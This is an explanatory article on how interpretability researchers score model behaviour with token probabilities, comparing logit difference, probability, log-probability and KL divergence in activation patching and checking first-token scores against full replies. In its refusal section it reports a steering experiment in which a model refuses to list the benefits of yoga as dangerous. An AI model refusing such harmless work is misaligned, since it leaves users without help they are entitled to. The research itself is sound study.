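# Validity of token-based behaviour metrics in mechanistic interpretability

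## What is a token-based metric of behaviour, and how does activation patching use it?

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that explains what a neural network does by examining the computations inside it. Most current work concerns large language models, which produce text by predicting one small piece after another. To find which part of a model is responsible for a behaviour, such as recalling a fact or refusing a dangerous request, researchers change something inside the model and check whether the behaviour changes too. One experiment can involve thousands of these changes. Reading the model's output after each one would take too long, so researchers usually measure the behaviour with a number instead.

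That number is often a token metric, a score computed only from the probabilities the model assigns to a few chosen pieces of text, called target tokens. For refusal, the target token may be "I", because many refusals begin with "I cannot". For sycophancy, which means agreeing with users at the expense of the truth, researchers can put two answers labelled A and B in the prompt and compare the probabilities of the two letters. For questions about a model's own states, they can use the probability of "yes". Each metric uses probabilities at a single point in the text to represent behaviour that may run over many sentences in ordinary use.

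### From text to logits

A language model splits its input into tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. The split differs from model to model. Meta's open-weight model Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits "Colosseum" into four tokens, according to *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan et al., 2026), a paper on teaching interpretability to non-experts.

The model converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. The running vector at each token position is called the residual stream. Each layer adds to the residual stream rather than overwriting it, so at any depth it equals the initial vector plus the outputs of all earlier components. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that this additive structure allows researchers to break a final prediction down into the contributions of single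 components.

Two kinds of component, attention heads and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), add to the residual stream. An attention head moves information between positions. It gathers information only from the current and earlier tokens, and adds the result to the current token's residual stream. An MLP transforms the information at each position separately. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), lists retrieving factual knowledge among the things MLPs often do. An activation is any vector the model computes along the way, such as the output of one head at one position.

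After the last layer the model computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary. A logit is a raw number, and only its size relative to the other logits matters. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each of them and dividing by the total:

p(a) = exp(z(a)) / Σ exp(z(t))

Here z(a) is the logit of token a, and the sum runs over all tokens t in the vocabulary. Taking the logarithm gives the log-probability:

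log p(a) = z(a) − log Σ exp(z(t))

The last term is the same for every token, so subtracting token b's log-probability from token a's cancels it and leaves z(a) − z(b), the logit difference. A logit difference of 4 means that token a is exp(4), or about 55, times as probable as token b. It does not determine how probable either token is, and the two together may have nearly all of the probability or hardly any.

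The model makes such a prediction at every position of the input, but a token metric normally uses only the one at the last token of the prompt. Computing the metric therefore takes a single run of the model. Generating a 300-token reply takes 300 runs, because the model produces one token at a time and runs again after appending each one to the input.

### The three runs of activation patching

Activation patching means running a model on one prompt while replacing chosen activations with those from another prompt. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes the procedure as three runs and illustrates it with an example involving two landmarks.

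1. In the clean run, the model processes "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the researcher saves its activations. The right continuation is "Paris".
2. In the corrupted run, the model processes "The Colosseum is in", for which the right continuation is "Rome". The researcher records the output.
3. In the patched run, the model processes "The Colosseum is in" again, but the researcher overwrites one activation, such as the output of one MLP at the last token of the landmark's name, with its saved counterpart from the clean run. All later computation proceeds from the altered value.

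If the output of the patched run moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", the replaced activation carries information that matters for the choice between the two cities. The researcher then repeats the patched run for the next component, and so on through all the heads, layers or positions of interest, to obtain a map of where patches have an effect. (One can also patch in the opposite direction, from the corrupted run into the clean one, which tests a different claim.)

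The word "corrupted" is a little misleading, since "The Colosseum is in" is a valid prompt with its own answer. The difference between the two prompts determines what patching can locate. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates this with variations on the same prompt. Patching between "The Colosseum is in" and its Italian equivalent locates the parts of the model that handle the language of the text. Patching between the Colosseum and the Louvre locates the parts that handle the landmark. Patching between "in the city of" and "in the country of" locates the parts that determine which attribute of the landmark the model retrieves. The experiment cannot detect whatever the two prompts have in common.

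To compare patches, the researcher needs a score. Zhang and Nanda recommend the logit difference, here the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome", though the probability of "Paris" alone is also in use and can lead to other conclusions. They then express the effect of a patch as a share of the distance between the two unpatched runs. This is the normalised recovery:

normalised recovery = (patched score − corrupted score) / (clean score − corrupted score)

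Suppose, for example, that the logit difference is 4 in the clean run, so that "Paris" is about 55 times as probable as "Rome", and −4 in the corrupted run, where the ratio is reversed. If patching one MLP raises the corrupted run's logit difference to 2, the recovery is (2 − (−4)) / (4 − (−4)) = 6/8 = 0.75. The patch has closed three quarters of the gap, and "Paris" is now about 7 times as probable as "Rome", although the prompt still mentions only the Colosseum.

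A recovery of 0 means that the patch did not change the score, and 1 means that it restored the score to its clean value. Recovery can also fall outside this range. Barez and colleagues warn that a patched score can overshoot the clean one or fall below the corrupted one, and that the denominator can come close to zero. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the clean and corrupted scores are 0.3 and 0.1. A patch that raises the score to 0.9 then has a recovery of 4, even though it changes the logit difference by only 0.8. Normalised recovery is therefore hard to judge without the two unpatched scores.

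This arithmetic produces a recovery and a map of components for any number computed from the model's output, whatever that number measures. The meaning of these results has to come from the choice of prompts and target tokens.

### The indirect-object task

Much of the method was developed on a task where that choice is easy. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, completes prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object. To find it, it is enough to discard the name that occurs twice and output the other. Wang and colleagues generated their sentences from 15 templates, filling in random single-token names, places and items.

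The main score was the logit of the indirect object ("Mary") minus the logit of the subject ("John"). It averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, which corresponds to a probability ratio of about 35 to 1, and the model ranked the indirect object above the subject in 99.3% of cases. But the mean probability of the right name was only 49%, with the rest going to the wrong name and all other tokens. The logit difference therefore measures which of the two names the model favours, not how likely it is to produce either one.

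The task also suits patching because changing one token can reverse the right answer without changing the prompt's length. Zhang and Nanda replaced the second "John" with "Mary" to make the corrupted prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to". Wang and colleagues instead compared their sentences with versions that contain three unrelated names, so that no single name is the obvious recipient. They used interventions of this kind to identify a circuit, a subset of the model's components and connections that they claim carries out the task. The circuit contains 26 attention heads in seven groups. Some detect the repeated name, others keep attention away from it, and others copy the remaining name to the output.

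The task has stayed popular because the right answer is a single token, which makes success easy to score. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), a study of the prompts on which GPT-2 small goes wrong, used it partly for this reason. The study reports an accuracy of 79.7%, well below the 99.3% reported by Wang and colleagues, who counted only whether the correct name ranked above the other. Even on this task, the success rate depends on the test setup, though there is no dispute about what counts as a right answer.

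### When the token is the behaviour, and when it is a sign of it

In the indirect-object task, outputting the token is the behaviour being studied. The researcher wants to know why the model names Mary, and the model names her by outputting "Mary", whatever text follows. The same is more or less true of "Paris" after "The Eiffel Tower is in".

Refusal is different because a model declines the user's request over the course of a whole reply. An opening "I" suggests that a refusal may follow, but "I can help with that" also starts with "I", and a refusal can start with another word. The score is still useful because, for a given model and kind of prompt, opening with "I" and refusing may occur together often enough.

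Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) write in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* that the most accurate way to tell whether a model refuses is to generate a full reply and assess it. Because that takes a lot of computation, they use what they describe as an efficient proxy. They add up the probabilities, at the start of the reply, of the tokens that typically begin the model's refusals, then convert the sum to log-odds. The target tokens vary with the model. For Google's Gemma models, the only target token is "I", as in "I cannot". For Alibaba's Qwen chat models, the set also includes "As", from "As an AI".

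The opening word can also depend on the kind of refusal. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) examines how Qwen3-1.7B, a small, later Qwen model, abstains from questions it cannot answer. The internal signal that marks these abstentions favours spelling variants of "as", followed by "there", the second most common opening. A score based only on "I" would miss such replies, and the omission would not be visible in the score.

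Arditi and colleagues needed a score that was quick to compute because they were testing many candidate steering vectors. A steering vector is a direction that a researcher adds to a model's activations to make a behaviour more or less likely. They compute each vector by averaging the activations over a set of harmful instructions and subtracting the average over a set of harmless ones. When they add the vector at one layer while the model processes a harmless request, the model tends to refuse it. In one of their examples, a model declines to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous. Steering raises the same measurement problem as patching, although a patch copies an activation from one particular run and a steering vector summarises many.

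A researcher might patch an activation from a harmful prompt into a harmless one and see the log-probability of "I" rise. To conclude that the patched component helps cause refusal, the researcher has to make three assumptions. The first is that "I" indicates refusal in this model and on these prompts. The second is that the patched position plays the same role in the harmless prompt as its counterpart does in the harmful one. The third is that the rise means the model has become more likely to refuse, not just more likely to begin a sentence with "I".

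Wang and colleagues could settle much of this through the design of their task. Their target tokens are the two possible answers, and their names always take one token, so swapping names leaves every other word in place. In some experiments they replaced a head's output with its average over many sentences. They averaged only within a template, because the same position can hold a verb in one template and a different part of speech in another. Two requests that people might actually send to a chatbot rarely align this well. Even "The Eiffel Tower" and "The Colosseum" may take different numbers of tokens, in which case the fourth token of one prompt may belong to the landmark's name while the fourth token of the other is already "is". Zhang and Nanda avoid this problem by requiring replacements of equal length. Prompts of unequal length need a position alignment, an explicit rule for which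 position in one corresponds to which in the other.

The assumption about the score is the hardest to guarantee through experimental design because it concerns text that the model has not yet written. Barez and colleagues observe that most current methods for finding circuits identify the computation that produces one specific token, and that doing the same for behaviour that unfolds over many tokens remains difficult. This is not a limitation when the behaviour is producing the single token "Mary", but a refusal unfolds over many tokens. The experiment explains how the model came to produce "I", and researchers can only check whether a refusal followed by generating the rest of the text.

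## Should the score be a probability, a log-probability or a logit difference?

After picking the target tokens, a researcher still has to choose a score. For the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the score could be the probability of "Mary", the logarithm of that probability, or the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". All three come from the same run of the model, but they can rank the same patches differently, which leads to different claims about which parts of the model matter.

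### The candidate scores

Let a be the right answer ("Mary"), b the wrong one ("John"), and z(t) the logit of token t. The probability, the log-probability and the logit difference are then p(a), log p(a) and z(a) − z(b). Two other scores are also common:

- Accuracy: the share of prompts on which z(a) is the highest logit in the vocabulary
- Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence: D(P_clean ‖ P) = Σ P_clean(t) · log(P_clean(t) / P(t))

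In the last formula, P_clean is the probability distribution over all next tokens in the clean run, and P is the distribution in the run under test. KL divergence needs no target tokens. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, whichever tokens account for the difference. A successful patch reduces the divergence, so the effect of a patch is D(P_clean ‖ P_corrupted) − D(P_clean ‖ P_patched). For the other scores, the effect is the patched score minus the corrupted score.

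One could also record z(a) alone. Heimersheim and Nanda call this somewhat unprincipled, because adding 1 to every logit changes z(a) without changing the model's output probabilities. They find that it still tends to work in practice, and that shifting the logits to have a mean of zero helps.

### Why probability distorts the size of an effect

Suppose that the model only ever chooses between two answers. The probability of the right one then depends on the logit difference d alone:

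p = 1 / (1 + exp(−d))

In this case d is also the log-odds of the right answer. A patch that adds 2 to d raises the probability from 0.7% to 4.7% if d starts at −5, a gain of 4 percentage points. If d starts at −1, the same patch raises it from 27% to 73%, a gain of 46 points. If d starts at 3, the gain is again 4 points. In general, a small change in d changes the probability p by about p(1 − p) times as much. This factor is largest when p is 50% and shrinks towards zero as p approaches 0% or 100%.

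The distortion matters because each component adds a vector to the residual stream, and the logits are roughly a linear function of the total (roughly, because the model rescales the total first). Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a component that always lowers the logit of a repeated name by 1. In the sentence about Mary and John, it adds 1 to the logit difference whatever the other components do. But its effect on the probability of "Mary" depends on the logits the other components produce, so a map of effects on probability partly reflects those components too.

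They illustrate this with a patching experiment on GPT-2 medium, using the prompt "The Eiffel tower is located in the city of". Around layer 17, the logit difference rises modestly while the probability of the right answer jumps. Someone who plotted only the probability might conclude that this layer is decisive.

Accuracy exaggerates thresholds even more. In the same experiment, the rank of the right answer jumps around layer 15, where its logit overtakes those of its last competitors, and does not respond to changes elsewhere. When ten components each contribute a little, accuracy can attribute the whole effect to the one that moves the right answer into first place, or attribute nothing to any of them. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise against using accuracy to search for contributing components, but consider it a good fit for confirming a finished circuit, where the question is whether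 the model gets the answer right.

One can defend probability in a similar way. If the question is how often a model would produce a word when it samples its replies at random, the answer is 4.7%, and the logit difference of −3 is only an intermediate step in calculating it. Probability is a poor measure of how much a component contributed, but it can capture exactly the change that a user of the model would notice.

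### What a single log-probability leaves out

Taking the logarithm removes the distortion at low probabilities. When z(a) rises by a small amount, log p(a) rises by 1 − p(a) times that amount, which is nearly the full amount while the answer is improbable. As p(a) approaches 1, this factor approaches zero and the score saturates. In the two-answer case, raising d from −8 to −4 raises the log-probability by 3.98, while raising d from 4 to 8 raises it by only 0.018. In the Eiffel Tower experiment, the log-probability levels off after layer 17, once "Paris" is the top prediction, although its logit lead over other tokens can still grow.

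A more serious problem is that the log-probability of "Mary" can rise either because a patch favours "Mary" over "John" or because it favours both names over other tokens. Suppose "Mary" and "John" each have a probability of 20%, and all other tokens share the remaining 60%. One patch adds 1 to the logits of both names, which raises "Mary" to 32%. A second patch raises "Mary" to 32% by adding 0.64 to its logit alone. "Mary" has the same probability and log-probability after either patch, but only the second patch bears on who received the drink. The logit difference between the names distinguishes the patches, because it stays at 0 after the first and rises to 0.64 after the second.

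Zhang and Nanda's main argument for the logit difference is that a head that boosts every name may be important to the sentence but does not belong to the circuit that picks the indirect object. Subtracting the logit of "John" from that of "Mary" cancels whatever the head adds equally to both. Any unequal effect on the two names still counts, so how well the cancellation works depends on the choice of the second token.

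Log-probability also doesn't distinguish between promoting "Mary" and suppressing other leading candidates, since either can raise it. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that these probably involve different mechanisms, which a researcher may want to track separately. The logit difference has the same weakness, since it can rise because the model promotes one of its two tokens or suppresses the other.

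### The same patches under different scores

Zhang and Nanda ran what they believe was the first systematic study of these choices. They varied both the score and the method of making the corrupted prompt, and found that the two interact.

One way to corrupt a prompt is symmetric token replacement, which swaps the key words for similar ones of equal length, such as the Eiffel Tower for the Colosseum. The other, Gaussian noising, keeps the prompt but adds random noise to the vectors that represent the key tokens at the model's input. The noise has three times the standard deviation of the model's token vectors. Noising is convenient because it needs no matching prompt, but a noised prompt has no answer of its own, so there is no natural "Rome" whose logit can be subtracted from that of "Paris". To compute a logit difference, Zhang and Nanda used the wrong answer from the replacement prompt.

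The factual recall experiment used GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, and 145 pairs of prompts. In one pair, "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of" should be completed with "baseball", and the same sentence about Don Shula with "football". The model gave the correct token an average probability of 49.0%, with a mean logit difference of 6.85. The experiment re-examined the hypothesis of Meng and colleagues (2022) that the model retrieves a fact in its early-to-middle MLPs while processing the last token of the subject, such as the end of "Honus Wagner". Meng and colleagues had corrupted prompts with noise and used probability as the metric.

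When Zhang and Nanda patched the MLPs of five neighbouring layers at a time at that token, noise produced a clear peak around layer 16. With replacement, the peak was hardly visible, whichever score they used. The peak was two to five times as high with noise as with replacement across the different numbers of layers they patched together.

Replacement sometimes concentrates the effects more than noise does. In addition and subtraction problems for GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, it concentrated them up to four times as strongly, and in multiplication the two methods nearly agreed. So Zhang and Nanda do not claim that noise inflates results in general. They suspect that noise pushes the model into states unlike those in training, and offer some evidence from the indirect-object task. The heads that copy the right name to the output normally give it 0.58 of their attention, but under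 noise they give 0.26 to one name and 0.21 to the other. Restoring an earlier group of heads that steers them brought the normalised logit difference back to 1.04 after replacement, but only to 0.49 after noise.

To compare the scores, they then patched the MLPs at every token position. They summed the effects over all layers at the last subject token and divided by the same sum for the tokens in the middle of the subject. After replacement, this ratio was 4.33 in probability and 1.22 in logit difference. After noise, it was 1.74 in probability and 0.77 in logit difference.

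The ratios compare positions in the prompt, so they do not measure how well the patches worked overall. When effects are measured in probability, the last subject token has clearly the largest effect under both corruption methods. With logit difference, it is only slightly ahead after replacement and falls behind the middle tokens after noise. Support for the claim that factual recall happens mainly at the last subject token therefore depends partly on the choice of score. The curvature of probability may be one reason, since it can magnify the effect of a strong patch more than the effects of several weak ones, but Zhang and Nanda did not isolate the cause.

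### Components that hurt the right answer

The indirect-object task allows a stricter comparison, because Wang and colleagues had already mapped its circuit by more laborious methods. In their circuit, heads 10.7 and 11.10 (numbered by layer, then head) work against the right answer by lowering the logit of the name they attend to. Heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 copy the right name to the output.

Zhang and Nanda patched each head of GPT-2 small and averaged the effect over 500 sentences. They counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the mean effect across all heads. They corrupted either the second "John" or the first mention of both names. The combinations detected the following heads.

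| Corrupted tokens and method | Score | Heads that help | Heads that hurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second "John", replaced | Logit difference | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Second "John", replaced | Probability | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7 |
| Second "John", replaced | KL divergence | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Second "John", noised | Logit difference | 3.0, 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
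| Second "John", noised | Probability | 3.0, 5.5, 7.9, 8.6 | 0.10, 10.7, 11.10 |
| Second "John", noised | KL divergence | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6 | 0.10, 10.7, 11.10 |
| First mention of both names, replaced | Logit difference | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| First mention of both names, replaced | Probability | 9.9 | none |
| First mention of both names, replaced | KL divergence | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | none |
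| First mention of both names, noised | Logit difference | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| First mention of both names, noised | Probability | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | none |
| First mention of both names, noised | KL divergence | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | none |

Only the logit difference identified both harmful heads in every setting. Head 0.10 detects repeated names and should help, but after noise was added, probability and KL divergence both wrongly marked it as harmful. Its effect measured by logit difference was also negative, but too small to count as a detection.

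When the second "John" was replaced, the probability metric did not detect head 11.10 because the right name had an average probability of only 0.03 in the corrupted run. A patch cannot push a probability below zero, so no patch could have an average effect lower than −0.03. The average effect over all heads was 0.003 with a standard deviation of 0.015, which put the threshold for detecting a harmful head at −0.027. A head could pass it only by removing almost all of the remaining probability, and head 11.10 had an effect of −0.022. When the second "John" was noised instead, the right name had a probability of 0.13, so its probability could drop further, and both harmful heads passed the threshold.

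To test this explanation, Zhang and Nanda replaced all three names in the sentence with unrelated ones, which cut the probability of the original right answer to 0.0005. They then could not detect either harmful head using probability, but still could using the logit difference, because it has no lower bound.

Probability also found fewer heads in two other tasks. In one, GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from the year 1745 to 17" with a later year. After token replacement, the logit difference identified five helpful heads and probability identified three. Earlier studies of the same task, using more sophisticated methods, had also found head 6.9, one of the heads that probability missed. In the other task, which involves completing the documentation of a Python function, the logit difference detected seven combinations of head and position, KL divergence three and probability two. A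 longer list is not necessarily better, but all three scores detected the two heads that earlier work had identified as moving the answer to the output.

The table also suggests that the choice of score may matter less than the choice of which names to corrupt. Corrupting the second "John" revealed at most one of the three heads that copy the name, whatever the score. Corrupting the first mention of both names revealed all three under most scores, but none of the heads that detect the repetition.

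### When damage looks like recovery

The logit difference can mislead because it rises when the wrong answer's logit falls, as well as when the right answer's logit rises. In a corrupted run, the wrong answer usually has a large lead to lose. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a patch that merely damages the model, pushing its output towards a uniform distribution, will raise the logit difference.

Suppose the logit difference is +5 in the clean run and −5 in the corrupted run, and a patch brings it to 0. The normalised recovery is (0 − (−5)) / (5 − (−5)) = 0.5. The patch may have restored half of what the corruption removed, or it may have broken the model so badly that every token in the vocabulary is equally likely. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, and with all the probability on the two names before the damage, the two cases compare as follows.

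| | Corrupted run | After partial restoration | After damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "Mary" | 0.7% | 50% | 0.002% |
| Probability of "John" | 99.3% | 50% | 0.002% |
| Log-probability of "Mary" | −5.0 | −0.7 | −10.8 |
| Log-probability of "John" | −0.01 | −0.7 | −10.8 |
| Logit difference | −5 | 0 | 0 |
| Normalised recovery | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| KL divergence from the clean run | 4.9 | 0.7 | 10.8 |

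Reporting the logit or log-probability of each answer alongside the difference distinguishes restoration from damage. A real restoration raises the value for "Mary", whereas damage lowers the values for both names, "John" more than "Mary". Log-probabilities are safer for this check because a raw logit can change without changing the output. Probability and KL divergence also expose the damage in this case, so they are worth computing even if the main result uses the logit difference.

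Damage to the model can look like recovery, to a degree that depends on the unpatched clean and corrupted scores. A completely flat output has a logit difference of 0, so its normalised recovery is −corrupted / (clean − corrupted). With a clean score of +2 and a corrupted score of −6, that is 6/8, or 0.75. If the corrupted score is 0, flattening the output gives no recovery. The risk is therefore greatest with the kind of corrupted prompt that Zhang and Nanda recommend, which has a definite answer of its own.

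The error also occurs when a researcher patches corrupted activations into the clean run. Damage lowers the logit difference from +5 towards 0, which makes the patched component look necessary for the right answer. The probability of "Mary" falls too, so it can no longer be used to detect the problem. The log-probability of "John" is more informative because it should rise if the patch carried over the other answer.

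Heimersheim and Nanda recommend computing many scores for every patch, since doing so takes almost no compute compared with running the model. Agreement between scores is stronger evidence than any one score. When the scores disagree, Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most.

### More than two answers

Many behaviours do not come down to two candidate words. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), at Google DeepMind, studied how models state their confidence in their own answers. They showed Gemma 3 27B, one of Google's open-weight models, a trivia question along with the answer it had given earlier. The model then had to choose one of ten labels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". Their main score generalises the logit difference:

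score = z(y*) − (1 / (K − 1)) · Σ z(k), summed over all k ≠ y*

Here y* is the label the model chose in the clean run, K is the number of labels (10), and the sum runs over the other nine. They preferred logits to probabilities because the model's computations are linear in the logits until the final softmax.

Averaging the alternatives can hide a change in the model's output. Suppose the original label has a logit of 6, one competitor has 8, and the other eight labels have 0. The alternatives average 0.9, so the score is still high, at 5.1, even though the model would now output the competitor. Kumaran and colleagues therefore also reported the first-token change rate, which is the share of trials on which the most likely first token differs from that of the clean run. This rate counts a change from "Almost certain" to "Highly likely" the same as a change from "Almost certain" to "No chance".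 They also converted each label to the midpoint of its probability range, so that "Highly likely" counts as 0.85. On this measure, the first change is 0.1 and the second is 0.9.

These measures make sense only if the first token identifies the label. Kumaran and colleagues took an existing prompt and changed the labels so that no two started with the same token. They also verified that the top-ranked token in a single run matched what the model wrote when it generated text.

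In their patching experiment, they corrupted the prompt by replacing the input vectors of the answer's tokens with averages from 100 other trials. On 200 high-confidence trials, the model's stated confidence fell to the lowest label, the first token changed every time, and the logit score fell to nearly zero. They then restored one position at a time. Restoring the line break right after the answer partly recovered all three measures, most strongly at layer 25. Restoring the final colon of the prompt recovered nearly everything in later layers, and restoring the token after the line break had almost no effect. Because the corrupted score was already close to zero, a patch that only flattened the ten logits could not have produced this recovery. For that reason, and because three different measures agree, the result is more convincing than a recovery in the logit score alone.

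*Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) applies a similar approach to questions with four options. It compares the change in the correct option's logit with the change in the mean logit of all four, and separately checks whether the correct option's logit becomes the highest. The paper's reason for using a relative score is that some components support the correct option by lowering the logits of the wrong ones.

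A different extension is needed when several words express the same answer. *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026), a study of moral judgement in language models, sums the probabilities of "Acceptable", "Yes" and their lower-case forms, and separately those of "Unacceptable", "No" and their lower-case forms. It then takes the difference between the logarithms of the two sums. In 59% of the test examples, the probability of "Acceptable" was below 0.1. Shifts that would be negligible in probability there remain visible on the logarithmic scale.

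Adding up logits is riskier. For the task about years, Zhang and Nanda used the sum of the logits for all later years minus the sum for all earlier ones. After "1745", 54 two-digit endings are later and 45 are earlier, so adding 1 to every logit would raise this score by 9 without changing the model's output probabilities. The problem disappears if the logits always average zero, or if the researcher adds up probabilities before taking logarithms.

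The refusal score of Arditi and colleagues has only one set of target tokens, which it compares with the rest of the vocabulary. For a single target token a, the log-odds are:

log(p(a) / (1 − p(a))) = z(a) − log Σ exp(z(t)), summed over all t ≠ a

The log-odds score avoids saturation, because it rises by exactly as much as z(a) does if the other logits do not change. It does not distinguish a patch that promotes "Mary" specifically from one that promotes names in general. In the earlier example, both patches raise the log-odds of "Mary" by 0.64, because the score compares "Mary" with all other tokens and "John" is only one of them. To use a logit difference for refusal, a researcher would have to choose one token to represent compliance, but a helpful reply can begin in many ways.

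### Current practice

By 2025 the logit difference had become the default score for tasks with a known right and wrong answer. The clearest sign is a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods by Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), *MIB*, which covers the indirect-object task, arithmetic and two sets of multiple-choice questions. Part of it tests how well a method finds circuits. The benchmark measures the faithfulness of a circuit, meaning how much of the model's behaviour it accounts for, with a formula much like normalised recovery:

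f = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(full model) − m(empty))

Here m is the logit difference, and the empty circuit is the model with every component disabled. Mueller and colleagues say that no metric is perfect and that the choice of metric helps to define the task. They cite Zhang and Nanda's evidence for using the logit difference, so its growing use is not independent confirmation that it is the best score. Zhang and Nanda tested models of up to 6 billion parameters, on tasks where a few tokens were enough to define success.

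Researchers who agree on the logit difference must still decide how to treat components that hurt the right answer. A circuit that omits them can outperform the full model and reach a faithfulness of, say, 1.2. Mueller and colleagues therefore compute two summaries over circuits of increasing size. The first is the area under the faithfulness curve, which increases with every gain in performance. The second is the area between the curve and 1, which counts the extra 0.2 as an error because the circuit no longer behaves like the model.

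*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), the report on a competition built on the benchmark, kept the logit difference and both summaries. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) describes these summaries as the usual way to summarise faithfulness. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) also uses the logit difference but objects to the second summary, because a method that correctly identifies strong harmful components will include them in its circuits, which makes the circuits less faithful and worsens the method's result.

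Researchers often add safeguards to the main score. *S^3martCirc* (2026) reports the drop in accuracy as well as the logit difference. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) uses normalised recovery but excludes pairs of prompts whose clean and corrupted scores are too close. In one task, this left 229 of 256 pairs.

*Failure by Interference* (2025), which examines why models miscount closing parentheses, uses a different score. It measures the correct token's logit relative to the highest logit and requires circuits to reach an average faithfulness of 0.9. Researchers using this score don't have to guess the competing token in advance. If the score is a plain ratio, however, it depends on the arbitrary baseline of the logits. If the correct token's logit is 10 and the highest is 12, the ratio is 0.83. Adding 10 to every logit raises the ratio to 0.91 without changing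 the model's output probabilities.

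## Does the first token predict what the model goes on to say?

A score taken at the start of a reply can represent the whole reply only if it predicts what the reply says. Researchers check this by letting the model write the full reply, labelling it, and comparing the label with the score. In tests on multiple-choice answers and refusals, the results range from near-perfect agreement to disagreement in most cases.

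### Chosen letter and written answer in the models of 2023 and 2024

Researchers often score multiple-choice tests by comparing the log-probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D" at the start of the reply and counting the highest as the model's answer. This method suits models that only continue text. Instruction-tuned models may start with "Sure" instead, in which case the researcher is comparing four letters at a point where the model would write none of them.

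*My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) measured how often the chosen letter and the written answer disagree. The researchers tested three sizes of Meta's Llama-2-Chat and three Mistral models. They used questions from MMLU, which tests knowledge in 57 subjects, and 414 questions about public issues from OpinionQA, a set of survey questions. They fine-tuned a classifier to identify the option given in each written survey answer. It agreed with human labels 99% of the time, compared with 55% for simple text matching.

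On the survey questions, the mismatch rate ranged from 66.2% for the smallest Llama model to 13.3% for the largest. The mismatch rate was also measured on MMLU, with a prompt that asked for a single letter.

| Model | Mismatch rate | Accuracy of written answers | Accuracy of first-token choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-Chat 7B | 51.4% | 41.0% | 34.9% |
| Llama-2-Chat 13B | 35.3% | 47.6% | 40.2% |
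| Llama-2-Chat 70B | 13.2% | 55.6% | 53.9% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 | 15.1% | 52.0% | 51.2% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.6% | 53.2% |
| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct | 9.0% | 66.3% | 65.9% |

Two methods can have similar accuracy and still disagree on many answers. For Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.2, the two accuracies differ by only 0.4 points, but the methods give different answers to one question in ten. Activation patching uses the score for each individual prompt, so the mismatch rate matters more there than the gap in accuracy.

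Refusals caused part of the mismatch on the survey questions, since the smallest Llama model declined to answer about half of them. But many mismatches occurred without a refusal. One prompt included a sample question with the line "Answer: C" to show the format. With this prompt, the largest Llama model's first-token choice was "C" about 85% of the time, compared with 32% when the prompt just asked it to start with a letter. Its written answers were spread more evenly over the options, so the example shifted the first-token probabilities much more than the written answers.

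*Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), by an overlapping team, added Google's Gemma-7B-Instruct and found a mismatch rate of 56.8% on MMLU. Gemma's written answers were right 50.8% of the time and its first-token choices 30.2%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. One reason is that Gemma usually began by repeating "Answer:", which made the letter the third token of the reply, while the Llama models began with a space. Using the third token for Gemma and the second for Llama made the choices slightly more stable under changes to the prompt, but the written answers were still more stable.

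They measured stability by changing a question several times and computing the entropy of the answers, which is zero if the answer never changes. When they reordered the options, Gemma's entropy was 0.87 bits for first-token choices and 0.56 for written answers. Both were 0.52 for Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.2, so the first token was about as good a measure as the text in the one model that nearly always starts its answer with the option letter.

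These models all came out in 2023 or early 2024, so their mismatch rates should not be assumed to hold for later models. Among the Llama models, mismatch fell as size increased, which suggests that better instruction following reduces it. Researchers can measure the mismatch for the model and prompt they are using, as Kumaran and colleagues did for Gemma 3 27B when they confirmed that the top-ranked first token matched the confidence label the model wrote.

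### Refusal-opening tokens as a score

Refusals can start in different ways, so the researcher has to decide which openings count. Arditi and colleagues use the log-odds that a reply starts with one of the model's typical refusal openings. This score is zero when those openings have half of the probability, and positive when they have more. For Gemma 2B, it separates harmful instructions from harmless ones. This result supports the score only indirectly, because it compares the score with the type of prompt rather than with the reply. The two comparisons give nearly the same result for a model that refuses almost every harmful request and almost no harmless one.

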